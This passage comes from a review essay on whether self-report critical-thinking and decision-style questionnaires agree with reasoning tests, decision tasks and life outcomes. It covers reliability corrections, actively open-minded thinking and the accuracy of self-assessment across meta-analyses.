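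Students' confidence in their critical thinking correlated weakly with their agreement with the experts (r = .12). The sample was small, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.05 to .29. More confident students were slightly less swayed by their own opinions (r = −.20), but they did no better on the Cognitive Reflection Test (r = −.05).

The questionnaire's two shorter subscales were more closely related to how students judged arguments. Students who valued critical thinking agreed more with the experts (.22), and students with more misconceptions agreed less (−.24). One of the four statements in the misconceptions subscale is that a very strong relationship between two variables shows that one causes the other. Agreeing with this false statement is a reasoning error, so the item is in effect a test question, which may explain part of the subscale's correlation with expert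 agreement. Neither subscale had a reliable relationship with the Cognitive Reflection Test (both −.10). The test was hard for these students, who solved an average of 0.8 of its three problems, and this will have lowered the correlations. Even so, their test scores correlated at .24 with agreement with the experts.

For *How Do Critical Thinking Ability and Critical Thinking Disposition Relate*, 314 Chinese students of statistics and mathematical finance completed five disposition subscales and two tests. One test was a Chinese version of the California skills test. The other had 20 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, in which logic conflicted with common knowledge. For example, if all fruits are sweet and bananas are not sweet, then bananas are not fruits. The conclusion is false but follows from the premises, which the researchers had told students to assume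 were true. The correct answers are determined by logic, so scoring does not depend on anyone's opinion.

The disposition subscales correlated at .05 to .13 with the skills test and at .04 to .16 with the syllogisms. Self-confidence had the highest correlation with both, although it was the subscale that did not predict analysis and evaluation among the American nursing students. With correlations this small, the order of the subscales may be largely due to chance.

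A study in Italy found much closer agreement. In *Development and psychometric properties of the critical thinking attitude scale*, Fabio and Antonietti (2025) gave 577 students a questionnaire of 26 statements, including "I am able to think logically" and "Others turn to me to solve their problems". Total scores correlated at .39 with scores on the Critical Reasoning Assessment, and they call this correlation "an objective indicator of critical thinking ability".

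In this assessment, students answer questions about three dilemmas, which concern genetics and choice, fairness, and compassion. Two experts rate the answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions, using a theory in which people progress from trusting authorities to accepting uncertainty and weighing evidence. The experts agreed with each other almost perfectly, and the scores do not depend on what students think of themselves, which is a clear advantage over another questionnaire. But the questions have no correct answers, and the experts assess students' outlook on knowledge and on other people's views rather than whether their conclusions are correct.

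Of the five dimensions, openness had the highest correlation with the questionnaire (.41), which also asks about openness. How students justify their views had the lowest (.12), although it is much closer to what a reasoning test measures. The correlation of .39 may therefore partly reflect students expressing the same open-minded attitudes both by ticking boxes and in their own words.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The correlation between the questionnaire and self-rated openness on a personality scale is .61 in the results table but .32 in the discussion. The table also marks a correlation of .21 as not significant, but with 577 students any correlation above about .08 would be significant. Either the marks are wrong or some of the figures come from a much smaller group, so the .39 needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

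### How closely tests agree with each other

Whether .20 is low depends on what a good measure could achieve. *Psychometric evaluation of the full and shortened versions of the WGCTA-II* (2026) reports results from 264 Slovak university students who took the Watson-Glaser appraisal and two versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. One version had number problems like the bat and the ball, and the other had verbal puzzles that need little or no arithmetic. The full Watson-Glaser correlated at .33 with the numerical version and .30 with the verbal one.

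The researchers also made a nine-question version of the Watson-Glaser. It correlated with the other test at .38, which is probably a little too high because they had chosen the nine questions using the same students' answers. In a new sample of 137 students, the correlation was .30. These correlations are low for two tests that have answer keys and should both reward careful thinking.

Correlations are somewhat higher between tests that are both called "critical thinking" tests. Facione lists correlations of .41 and .54 between the California skills test and the Watson-Glaser, from samples of 139 and 65 people. In *Measurement and Meaning of Critical Thinking*, a draft report for a US National Research Council workshop, Kuncel (2011) pooled five studies with 1,507 people and found an average correlation of .41 between different critical thinking tests. That is low for educational testing.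 The reading and writing parts of the SAT, the American college admission test, correlate at .71.

A realistic target for the correlation between a questionnaire and a reasoning test is therefore between .30 and .55, since most reasoning tests do not themselves achieve .70. The nursing students' correlation of .20 is somewhat below that range.

The fairest comparisons use the same people for every measure. Among the Chinese students, the two tests correlated at .33 with each other, while no disposition subscale correlated above .16 with either test. Among the Derby students, valuing critical thinking predicted agreement with the experts about as well as the Cognitive Reflection Test did (.22 against .24), but confidence predicted it only half as well. Even these comparisons slightly favour the tests, because someone who reads quickly, or who tries hard on anything with a right answer, will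 do well on both. This raises the correlation between the tests, just as generous self-rating raises the correlation between two questionnaires.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Some of the disagreement between a questionnaire and a test comes from random error. Suppose that each observed score is the sum of a true score and an error, and that the errors are unrelated to anything else. The errors then do nothing to make the two sets of scores rise and fall together, but they do spread each set out more, and this lowers the correlation. In these terms, reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. It follows that the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Rearranged, the formula estimates what the correlation would be if both measures were free of random error:

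true *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of scale × reliability of test)

The observed correlation among the new nursing students was .20. If the questionnaire's reliability is .90 and the test's is .60, the correlation corrected for unreliability is .20 / √(.90 × .60) = .27. *How Do Critical Thinking Ability and Critical Thinking Disposition Relate* reports an alpha of .50 for the Chinese skills test, which would raise the corrected correlation only to .30.

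The same calculation works for the other studies that report reliabilities:

| Measures | Observed correlation | Reliabilities | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: questionnaire and skills test | .20 | .90 and .60 | .27 |
| Italian attitude scale and rated dilemmas | .39 | .93 and .87 | .43 |
| Chinese self-confidence subscale and skills test | .13 | .89 and .50 | .19 |
| Chinese self-confidence subscale and syllogisms | .16 | .89 and .94 | .17 |
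| Skills test and syllogisms, same Chinese students | .33 | .50 and .94 | .48 |

The alpha of .89 is for the whole Chinese inventory. The self-confidence subscale alone is probably less reliable, but even with a reliability of .70, its corrected correlations would be only .22 and .20. Correction raises the correlation between the two tests by more, which widens the gap between that correlation and the questionnaire's.

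Unreliable measurement can explain little of the weak correlation between the inventory and the test. If the true correlation were .70, the two reliabilities would have to multiply to about .08 to produce the nursing students' .20. If the inventory's reliability was .90, the test's would have to be about .09, which would make its scores almost entirely random error. Such an unreliable test could not have correlated at .72 with total scores on the Graduate Record Exam, an American test for entry to graduate school, as the California skills test did among 143 nursing graduate students in Facione's data.

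The formula corrects only for random error. If some people rate themselves generously on every statement, their answers are consistent, which raises alpha, and the formula treats their generosity as part of the true score. The .27 then estimates how reasoning skill relates to a mixture of disposition and generous self-rating.

Whether to correct the correlation for measurement error depends on how the scores will be used. A psychologist who wants to know how closely disposition and skill are related in principle has good reason to correct it, provided the uncorrected figure is also reported. For an employer or college that selects people by their questionnaire scores, the uncorrected correlation of .20 is the relevant one, because those scores contain measurement error.

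### Typical behaviour and best effort

A low correlation between a questionnaire and a reasoning test need not mean that the questionnaire has failed, because the questionnaire may measure typical behaviour while the test measures best effort. Kuncel calls this the difference between "will do" and "can do". It is a better defence of questionnaires than unreliability. For example, a driver may pass her driving test without a fault and still speed to work every morning. The test shows how well she can drive when an examiner is watching, and a question about her habits is meant to show how she usually drives.

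A low correlation between questionnaire and reasoning test scores could mean that dispositions and skills are separate, but it could also mean that people are bad at describing their own thinking. Researchers have tended to interpret whatever correlation they find as favourable. *Enhancing academic success in higher education* takes low to moderate correlations as support for the view that skills are relatively independent of dispositions, while Fabio and Antonietti take a higher one as evidence that their questionnaire is valid. If both interpretations are accepted, no correlation can count against a questionnaire. Defending questionnaires despite low correlations therefore requires evidence that the answers describe people's typical behaviour.

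Some evidence comes from other people's descriptions. In a study that Facione reports, twenty experts each sorted 100 descriptions of personality by how well they fitted the ideal critical thinker, and the researcher merged the results into one profile. Among 91 undergraduates, this profile correlated at .36 with students' scores on the disposition inventory and at .32 with data from their peers. The peer result is encouraging because peers have less reason to exaggerate a student's strengths than the student does. But what students say about themselves may also influence their peers, and a general impression of someone's character doesn't show whether she checks her sources.

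Facione also argues that students answer honestly. Almost anyone at a university could see that the right response to "To get people to agree with me I would give any reason that worked" is to disagree. Yet students' average score on truth-seeking, the subscale that includes this statement, falls in the ambivalent range. Students who wanted to look good would have scored higher. The argument is reasonable, but students who habitually agree with every statement would also get low scores on this subscale, and honest answers can still be mistaken.

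Grades provide another check because they depend on months of mostly unsupervised work, which habits should affect. Among the Derby students in *Development of the Critical Thinking Toolkit (CriTT)*, the Cognitive Reflection Test accounted for 8.3% of the variation in grades, and adding the three questionnaire subscales accounted for another 11%. The questionnaire evidently measured something related to grades that the test did not.

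It is less clear that the questionnaire was measuring habitual critical thinking. The subscales for valuing critical thinking and for misconceptions contributed significantly, but the one for confidence and behaviour did not (*p* = .08). The valuing subscale includes the item "I will get higher grades if I think critically", and a student may agree with it because she has worked out what her lecturers reward.

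Results for other students are similar. Kuncel found that grades correlate on average .27 with critical thinking tests and .24 with disposition questionnaires. *Disposition, critical thinking skills and academic success in university students*, a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 30 studies and found an average correlation of .26, but with significant differences between measures of skills and of dispositions. The two kinds of measure may therefore not predict academic success equally well everywhere.

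If questionnaires capture what people do unprompted, as the defence holds, they should agree best with tests that leave people to notice for themselves that they need to think. The Cognitive Reflection Test comes closest to this, since the bat-and-ball problem contains no hint that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Yet none of the three Derby subscales predicted scores on it, and neither did a scale about AI use described in a later section. The prediction has failed so far, although a three-problem test that depends partly on arithmetic cannot settle the matter.

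Tests do not always measure best effort either. Facione worries that students may not try, and may just guess, when nothing is at stake. People who enjoy thinking would presumably try harder and score higher as a result, so the observed correlation of .20 could overstate the link between disposition and ability.

The difference between typical behaviour and best effort justifies some uses of a questionnaire. A university could use one to find out how its students say they approach problems, or to look for students who do well on tests but say they seldom check anything. These students may need encouragement more than another course in logic. But the difference doesn't justify using a questionnaire in place of a test. Defenders of disposition scales themselves say the scales were never meant to measure how well people reason. A researcher who gives people only such a scale therefore cannot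 conclude that they reason well, or that a course has improved their reasoning.

### Whether critical thinking is one ability

So far the tests have served as the standard, but Kuncel criticises them too. He argues that there is no general critical thinking ability that is separate from intelligence and applies to every task. In his view, there are only specific skills, such as seeing that a correlation does not prove a cause, or knowing that averages from large samples are more trustworthy than averages from small ones. Each is useful for some decisions and irrelevant to others. For example, Kuncel did not need to know about sample sizes for any of the many decisions he made while installing a closet organiser and an attic staircase.

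Part of his evidence is statistical. Critical thinking tests correlate at .41 with each other but at .48 with ordinary tests of cognitive ability, such as the SAT (the average of 19 correlations from 6,461 people). If critical thinking were a separate general ability, its tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of something else. Disposition questionnaires correlate at only .21 with cognitive ability, so they are at least more distinct from it than the critical thinking tests are.

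The rest of the evidence comes from studies of teaching. Kuncel describes 1987 experiments by Nisbett and colleagues, in which people who had learned to reason about sample size in one subject, such as sport, could still apply the idea to another, such as ability testing, two weeks later. But improving at one kind of reasoning did not make people better at other kinds. During graduate school, psychology students improved considerably at statistical and methodological reasoning, while chemistry students hardly improved. Kuncel doubts that this makes chemists poor thinkers. Psychologists must constantly ask whether the people who volunteered for a study differ from those who did not, a problem chemists don't face with the substances they study.

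Judging a claim well also takes specific knowledge. An American presidential candidate once claimed that his country's health care was superior because 82% of men with prostate cancer were alive five years after diagnosis, compared with 44% in the United Kingdom. But American doctors used a screening test that found the disease much earlier, so the five years started sooner, and death rates in the two countries were practically the same. A listener who truthfully says that she questions statistics might question this one and still accept it because she doesn't know about the screening.

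Kuncel's case has weaknesses. His correlation of .41 between the tests comes from only five studies, and some of the tests' disagreement must come from their unreliability. If each test had a reliability of .70, the corrected correlation would be .59. Kuncel thinks unreliability explains some of the disagreement but not all of it. The experiments on sample size also count partly against him, because a skill that carries over from sport to ability testing is not tied to one subject. The evidence supports the existence of skills narrower than "critical thinking" but broader than a single school subject. Anything else the tests have in common could be mostly general intelligence.

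If this is right, a questionnaire cannot be judged by its correlation with a single test alone, since each test covers only some of the skills. But the argument is a bigger problem for the questionnaires than for the tests. In *Development of the Critical Thinking Toolkit (CriTT)*, the statement most closely tied to the confidence factor, with a loading of .83, is "Generally I am a good critical thinker". If there is no general skill, respondents have nothing definite to rate. They might be thinking of their essays, their arguments with friends or their exam results.

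A fairer comparison would use a questionnaire and a test that measure the same single skill. The Derby study came close to this for arguments, with a correlation of .12, although its subscale also included 16 other statements. Facione's 35 pairs were less closely matched, because valuing reasons and evidence is not the same as being skilled at analysis. His correlations may also be too low, since scores for parts of a test are often very unreliable. The five parts of the Slovak Watson-Glaser, for example, had alphas of only .23 to .51. If reliability were .40 for the test score and .70 for the disposition score, correcting for it would raise his highest correlation from .194 to about .37. Better measures of single skills might, but would not necessarily, show moderate agreement.

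Kuncel's argument is compatible with questionnaires about particular habits in particular situations, but it does not support using a total score, from either a questionnaire or a test, to rank people as better or worse critical thinkers. A researcher who wants to know whether people check their sources before making a decision would do better to ask only about that and compare the answers with a record of which sources they opened.

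## Questionnaires compared with decisions and their outcomes

People who say they decide carefully may score no higher than others on a reasoning test and still make better decisions. To check this, researchers need a standard for good decisions, which is harder to establish than the correct answer to a syllogism.

### What counts as a good decision

Suppose a traveller works out that an insurance policy is overpriced, declines it and then breaks her leg abroad. She decided sensibly but was unlucky, so researchers cannot judge a single decision by its result. They either examine how people decide or combine many results and hope that luck evens out.

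Researchers can examine how people decide by looking for contradictions. "20% fat" and "80% lean" describe the same beef, so a shopper who likes the meat only under the second label is responding to the label. Researchers can detect this without knowing how much fat she should eat. But consistency is a limited standard, because a shopper can give the same answer under both labels and still be wrong.

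Researchers can check forecasts directly against events, usually with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, they square the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), then add up the squares. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 75% on an event that then happens. Her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If the event had not happened, she would have scored 1.125, and a forecaster who had put 95% on it would have scored 1.805. Both scores are worse than the 0.5 that someone gets by always answering 50%.

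Researchers can also record how much information people collect before they decide, although more is not always better, because searching takes time and some information is misleading. Or they can ask people what has gone wrong in their lives, such as debts, lost keys and arrests. These outcomes matter most to the people concerned, but they depend partly on luck and money.

### Decision tasks and bad outcomes

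Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020), in *Decision-Making Competence*, define this competence as the ability to make better decisions, judged by principles from models of rational choice. In 2007 they had published a set of tasks to measure it, the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, together with the Decision Outcome Inventory, a list of things that can happen to people who decide badly. They gave both to 360 people aged 18 to 88 from the Pittsburgh area, whom they recruited through social service organisations and other community groups. The battery has six tasks:

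| Task | Example | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | Rate beef that is "20% fat" and, later, beef that is "80% lean" | Similar ratings |
| Recognising social norms | Estimate how many of 100 people your age would say stealing is sometimes OK | Estimates that follow what participants actually said |
| Under/overconfidence | Mark "Alcohol causes dehydration" true or false, and say how sure you are | Average confidence close to the percentage of correct answers |
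| Applying decision rules | Choose a DVD player for a buyer who insists on a very reliable brand | The player that fits the rule |
| Consistency in risk perception | Give the chance that you will have a car accident next year, and the chance that you will not | Answers that add up to 100% |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Decide whether to go on eating a dessert you have ordered but no longer want | Stopping |

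The outcome inventory covers 41 events in the previous ten years, from throwing out spoiled food to losing a home through foreclosure. Scores on the tasks correlated at .29 with avoiding these events, according to the *Adult - Decision Making Competence (ADMC)* page in the UBC Sauder business school's online catalogue of decision measures. At that correlation, about 59 of every 100 people in the upper half on the tasks would also be in the upper half for avoiding the events. Task scores correlated more strongly, at .61, with Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns.

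*Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015) reports that 33 of the 41 events were less common among people with higher task scores. Two of the eight exceptions were statistically significant. High scorers were more likely to have got lost while driving and to have owed more than $5,000 on a credit card. The debt result may partly reflect who can borrow that much. Some events are also ambiguous. For example, a divorce may be the best way out of a bad marriage.

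People recruited through organisations serving poorer areas had much lower task scores (*r* = −.52) and also reported more bad outcomes. Allowing for this difference weakened the link between task scores and outcomes but did not remove it. Good decision making seemed to do most to prevent events such as eviction, foreclosure and quitting a job after a week. In *Robustness of Decision Making Competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) followed young people for 11 years and found less risky and antisocial behaviour among those with higher competence scores.

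### What people say about how they decide

The Pittsburgh participants also described their own decision styles. UBC Sauder's *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)* page lists the statements for five styles and their correlations with both measures:

| Style | Sample statement | Correlation with decision tasks | Correlation with avoiding bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way" | .22 | .21 |
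| Intuitive | "When I make decisions, I tend to rely on my intuition" | .09 (not significant) | .16 |
| Dependent | "I rarely make important decisions without consulting other people" | .03 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Avoidant | "I avoid making important decisions until the pressure is on" | −.21 | −.29 |
| Spontaneous | "I generally make snap decisions" | −.29 | −.33 |

People who called themselves logical made slightly better decisions. Rational style correlated .22 with performance on the tasks, about the same as the correlation between the California inventory and skills test among new nursing students (.20). With a correlation of .22, 57 of every 100 people in the upper half for rational style would also be in the upper half on the tasks.

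Admitting to snap decisions was at least as informative as claiming to be logical. When the researchers analysed these styles together with three similar scales, the spontaneous style still predicted both task scores and outcomes, but the rational style predicted neither. The wish to look good seems to affect both answers, so this difference may not mean that people are more truthful about their faults. In Thunholm's study of military officers, a measure of the wish to look good correlated at .20 with the rational style and −.18 with the spontaneous style.

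The correlations with the tasks are better evidence than those with outcomes, because participants reported the outcomes themselves. People who are willing to admit to snap decisions may also be more willing to admit to bad outcomes, such as a night in jail. Age may explain why intuition was linked to outcomes but not to the tasks, since older participants described themselves as more intuitive and reported fewer bad outcomes.

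People who described themselves as maximisers, who look for the best option instead of one that is good enough, did slightly worse on the decision tasks (−.19). Some of the maximising statements, such as one about struggling to pick the best video to rent, may measure frustration more than care. Scores on a scale about taking action to deal with difficulties, which includes a statement about promptly correcting one's mistakes, correlated positively with performance (.28).

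### Halpern scores and negative life events

Butler adapted the outcome inventory for students to test whether scores on the Halpern assessment predict what happens to people. She and her colleagues shortened the period it covers from ten years to six months and added 20 questions, including one about forgetting an exam. They kept the original's rule that most bad events count only if the respondent had the opportunity to experience them.

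Butler's review uses the example of drink-driving to show why the inventory has to account for opportunity. A person with no arrest for it may have decided well, or may never drive. The inventory therefore asks about the neutral event that makes the bad one possible, and the score is the number of bad events experienced divided by the number possible. A student who experienced 10 of 40 possible events scores .25, while one who experienced 8 of 20 scores .40, a worse result despite fewer bad events. The correction is only partial, because the inventory treats someone who drives every day the same as someone who drives once a month, even though the daily driver has far more chances of an accident.

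*Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment Predicts Real‐World Outcomes of Critical Thinking* (Butler, 2012) reports a correlation of −.38 between test scores and negative life events among 133 American students and other adults. At that correlation, about 62 of every 100 people in the upper half on the test would have fewer negative life events than average. Butler and colleagues reported a similar result, but it came from the same American study, so it is not a second confirmation. Their Irish data do provide one, but from only 72 psychology students. The correlation in that sample was −.28, and the true value could be anywhere from about −.05 to −.48.

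Butler, Pentoney and Bong (2017), in *Predicting real-world outcomes*, concluded that critical thinking predicts life events better than intelligence does. Among their 244 participants, scores on the Halpern assessment correlated at −.330 with negative life events, and intelligence test scores correlated at −.264. Adding the Halpern scores to the intelligence scores also improved the prediction. But Brown and Ritchie (2019), in *Just another week in real-world science*, point out that this does not make the Halpern assessment the stronger predictor, because a weaker predictor can also improve a prediction if it adds information that the stronger one lacks. They tested the difference between the two correlations directly and found it was not significant (*p* = .33).

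Brown and Ritchie also found that the published figures conflict. In a regression with two predictors, the standardised weight of each can be calculated from the correlations. Since the two tests correlated at .380, the weight for critical thinking should be (−.330 + .264 × .380) / (1 − .380²) = −.268, but the article gives −.323. The journal agreed only to correct a missing minus sign. If the correlations are right, they still support the more modest conclusion that intelligence alone accounts for about 7% of the variation in life events and the two tests together account for about 13%.

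All these life events are self-reported, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that good critical thinkers may know better which behaviours not to report. Some of the added questions ask whether respondents own a lucky object, have paid to speak to a psychic or have found their horoscope accurate. These are signs of poor reasoning more than consequences of it, so they could strengthen the correlation without showing that good thinkers manage their lives better.

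The main limitation of these studies for anyone choosing a questionnaire is that they used a scored test as the predictor. Butler and colleagues tried a critical thinking disposition scale alongside the inventory, but dropped it because answers to its items were too inconsistent with one another. Their results therefore cannot show that self-reported critical thinking predicts life events.

### Actively open-minded thinking

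The questionnaire with the best record of predicting performance is about actively open-minded thinking. The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses this term for looking for evidence against one's favoured view, giving it fair weight and spending enough time on a problem. The current version has 11 statements. Good thinkers should agree that "people should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong" and that "there is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues". They should disagree that "it is OK to ignore evidence against your established beliefs" and that "changing your mind is a sign of weakness", a statement that also appears in the California inventory.

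None of the 11 statements contains the word "I". Respondents give their opinion of how people should think, without describing or rating themselves. UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* page therefore warns that the scale "is not a measure of thinking itself".

In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) tested whether these opinions predict what people do. They showed 183 people collections of objects, such as balls in four colours, for four seconds at a time. Participants had to name the most common type and give a range they were 80% sure contained the total number. They could look again as often as they liked before answering.

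People with higher scores on the questionnaire looked more often (*r* = .25), named the right type more often (*r* = .18) and gave ranges that more often contained the true number (*r* = .28). Their extra looks accounted for much of their advantage. Accuracy was not predicted by the Cognitive Reflection Test or by scales for enjoyment of thinking, perseverance and maximising.

The researchers then repeated the tasks with 220 other people but fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight. The questionnaire no longer predicted accuracy. This suggests but does not establish that open-minded participants had done better because they collected more information, not because they used it better. The correlation with fixed looks could have been as high as .11, which is not far below .18, so chance may explain some of the difference.

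In a more realistic task, 200 people predicted the winners of ten past American football games. Before each prediction they could ask for up to ten facts, such as a team's recent results or injuries. High scorers on the questionnaire asked for more facts, and they predicted more accurately in the six games won by the team with the better record (*r* = .21). In the other four games the team with the worse record won, so the facts favored the loser. People who had asked for more facts did considerably worse on these games (*r* = −.50), and high scorers did slightly but not significantly worse. Nobody can know in advance which games will be upsets, so accuracy should be judged over all ten games, where the high scorers' advantage must have been smaller than in the six alone.

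Forecasts of world events provide a harder test. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years, and scored them with the Brier rule. Open-mindedness was among the main predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability, political knowledge, training, teamwork and how often people updated their forecasts. The forecasters all had degrees and had volunteered for a long tournament, so they were not typical of the public. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a later tournament and singled out intelligence as a consistent predictor among the traits they compared. As results accumulated, a forecaster's record came to predict accuracy better than any trait, so an employer who has such records has little need for a questionnaire.

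*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) provides the widest evidence. The study used a longer scale of 30 statements, some of which describe the respondent. Scores on the scale correlated with scores on all 20 parts of a test of rational thinking, which covers subjects such as probability and overconfidence. For 17 of the 20 parts, adding the scale improved predictions based on cognitive ability. No other questionnaire in this field has a comparable record, although Stanovich and Toplak developed both the scale and the test.

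### Where the scale fails

People who score high on actively open-minded thinking are no better than low scorers at avoiding myside bias, the tendency to favour arguments for one's own side. This is surprising, because avoiding that bias is almost the definition of such thinking. Stanovich and Toplak describe studies in which people listed arguments on both sides of an issue. Most gave more arguments for their own side, and high scorers did so as much as low scorers. In one study of climate change, liberals and conservatives with high scores disagreed more than those with low scores, although another study did not replicate this.

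The wording may explain part of the failure. A respondent who agrees that beliefs should change with the evidence may be thinking of a minor belief, such as which supermarket is better, and still be unwilling to change her mind about how to vote. A religious respondent may think of her faith and disagree. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the scale's correlation with religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20. *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020) also asked about beliefs in its first study and opinions in the next two. Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a 13-statement scale that avoids the word "belief".

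*Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* reports another contrary result, this time on framing. People chose between a disease treatment with a certain outcome and one that was a gamble, and the same outcomes were worded as either gains or losses. The wording had a larger effect on people with higher open-mindedness scores (*p* = .03). This shows that the scale's success depends on the task, though a single result of this strength does not outweigh the many studies in the other direction.

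One response to these failures is to observe open-mindedness directly. *The Ideological Turing Test* proposes a behavioural measure named after the challenge of stating an opponent's view so well that people who hold it think you do too, which takes more than agreeing that other views deserve a hearing.

### Why a standard may predict better than a self-rating

A respondent can rate "I am a good problem solver" accurately only if she knows how well she solves problems and how well other people do. She only has to know her own opinion to say whether people should look for reasons why they might be wrong. She may still give the answer that looks best, but it is less obvious which answer that is, because many people admire confidence and loyalty to one's beliefs and would not be embarrassed to say so.

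People's opinions about changing their minds may also affect how much evidence they look for. Someone who expects to be wrong sometimes has more reason to keep looking after reaching an answer than someone who thinks changing one's mind is weak. This fits Haran and colleagues' finding that high scorers collected more information. In a related explanation, Stanovich and Toplak argue that the scale reflects a willingness to set aside the first answer that comes to mind and imagine alternatives, which many reasoning problems require.

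The questionnaire may also be partly a knowledge test. People who have learned what good reasoning involves will recognise the better answers and also do better on reasoning problems. The misconceptions subscale in the Derby study of psychology students probably worked in this way. Cognitive ability cannot fully explain the link between questionnaire scores and performance, because the scale helped predict performance beyond cognitive ability on 17 parts of Stanovich and Toplak's test, but specific training in reasoning might explain more of it. If so, the questionnaire would still be useful for predicting performance in research, but less suitable for judging a course that teaches students to value open-mindedness, because they could learn to endorse the statements without changing how they decide.

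To test whether standards predict better than self-ratings, researchers would have to give the same people both kinds of statement and then observe their decisions. In the Derby results, valuing critical thinking was a better predictor than confidence of how well students judged arguments. This is a hint that standards do predict better, but the sample was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

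## How well people estimate their own ability

A person who rates the statement "I am a good problem solver" is estimating her own ability. Researchers have compared such estimates with grades, test scores and supervisors' ratings in thousands of studies, on subjects from grammar to basketball. There is far more evidence about self-assessment in general than about self-assessed critical thinking, and the general evidence helps explain why confidence predicted reasoning so poorly in the Derby study.

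People can rank themselves wrongly against others, or they can rate themselves too high or too low. A correlation between self-ratings and scores detects only errors in ranking, so it misses a class in which everyone overestimates by the same amount. A class's average guess can also be right when its ranking is wrong. If four students get 4, 8, 12 and 16 questions right on a test of 20 but guess 12, 4, 16 and 8, their average guess is exactly right, but the correlation between guesses and scores is 0. A researcher who only wants to compare students with each other can tolerate overestimates as long as the ranking is right, but overestimates would mislead a university that wants to know whether its students reason well enough to graduate.

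### How well people rank themselves

In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with outside measures of those abilities. The average correlation was .29. At that correlation, 59 of every 100 people who rate themselves in the upper half are in the upper half. All 22 correlations were positive, and all but one were between .09 and .39.

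| Ability | Meta-analyses | Average correlation | Of 100 people in the upper half by self-rating, number in the upper half by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | .63 | 72 |
| Academic work | 7 | .33 | 61 |
| Intelligence | 1 | .33 | 61 |
| Sport | 2 | .31 | 60 |
| Work skills | 6 | .26 | 58 |
| Medical skills | 1 | .22 | 57 |
| Memory | 1 | .15 | 55 |
| Reading nonverbal signals | 1 | .09 | 53 |

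Measurement error explains some of the shortfall. Ten of the meta-analyses reported correlations both with and without a correction for it, and the correction raised their average from .27 to .35.

Later work on narrower questions found almost the same figure. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig, 2024) found a correlation of .30 between self-assessed intelligence and test scores, from 115 samples with 36,833 people. An earlier master's thesis, *You (don't) know best what you can do* (Patzl, 2021), found .31 from 98 studies with 54,566 people. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis of how well people judge their performance on particular tasks, found .32.

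This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because the analyses share data. Patzl and colleagues took their older studies from a 2012 meta-analysis that is also one of the 22 meta-analyses Zell and Krizan included. Patzl and colleagues also found signs that small studies with low correlations had gone unpublished, although three methods designed to allow for selective publication still gave estimates of .27 to .31. The true average is unlikely to be much above .35 or much below .25.

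### When people do better

Zell and Krizan also compared the conditions under which people had judged themselves:

| Higher correlation | | Lower correlation | | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a specific ability | .28 | Question about a general ability | .18 | 7 |
| Objective scoring | .30 | Scoring by another person's judgement | .22 | 4 for each |
| Familiar task | .32 | Unfamiliar task | .26 | 2 |
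| Simple task | .32 | Complex task | .20 | 2 |
| Self-rating after the task | .29 | Self-rating before the task | .27 | 4 |

The comparison between specific and general questions has the most data behind it. A basketball player who estimates how many free throws she will make has to judge that one skill, but if she rates how athletic she is, she can choose which skills count, and people tend to choose the ones they are good at. A sprinter and a golfer may both rate themselves very athletic and be right by their own definitions, but no single test of athletic ability will match both ratings.

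The other differences are less certain. Zell and Krizan did not test any of them for statistical significance, and only two meta-analyses covered familiarity and complexity. The average for simple tasks combines two very different correlations, .10 and .53. The higher correlation with objective scoring may not reflect better self-knowledge, because a supervisor who judges employees inconsistently will lower the correlation however well the employees know themselves.

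Asking people about a specific ability does not always make their estimates more accurate. Patzl and colleagues found correlations between self-estimated and measured ability of .31 for verbal ability and .25 for spatial ability, no better than the .31 for general intelligence. Only the correlation for numerical ability was clearly higher, at .43. Numerical ability may be easier to judge because schools mark so much arithmetic as right or wrong. Students also judged their intelligence more accurately than the general public did (.33 against .25), even though students are probably more alike in intelligence, which would normally lower the correlation. Patzl and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback matters for accuracy.

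Two obvious ways to make self-ratings more accurate have done little. Self-ratings correlated with performance at about .35 when people were asked to compare themselves with others and .25 when they were not, but the difference was no longer significant once Patzl and colleagues controlled for the ability in question, the type of sample and the order of the measures. Letting people take the test first hardly helps, as the last row of the table shows. Zell and Krizan suggest that this is because people's impression of a test reflects what they already thought of their ability. People who think they are bad at something find the same test harder than people who think they are good at it, even when both get the same score.

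Language learners are the best example of accurate self-assessment. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* pooled 67 studies with more than 68,500 people and found a correlation of .466. This is well below the .63 in Zell and Krizan's table, which came from only 2,492 people, but well above the average for other abilities. At .466, about 65 of every 100 learners who rate themselves in the upper half belong there. The correlation depended on whether learners had training in self-assessment and on the criteria they were given, but not on which language skill they were judging.

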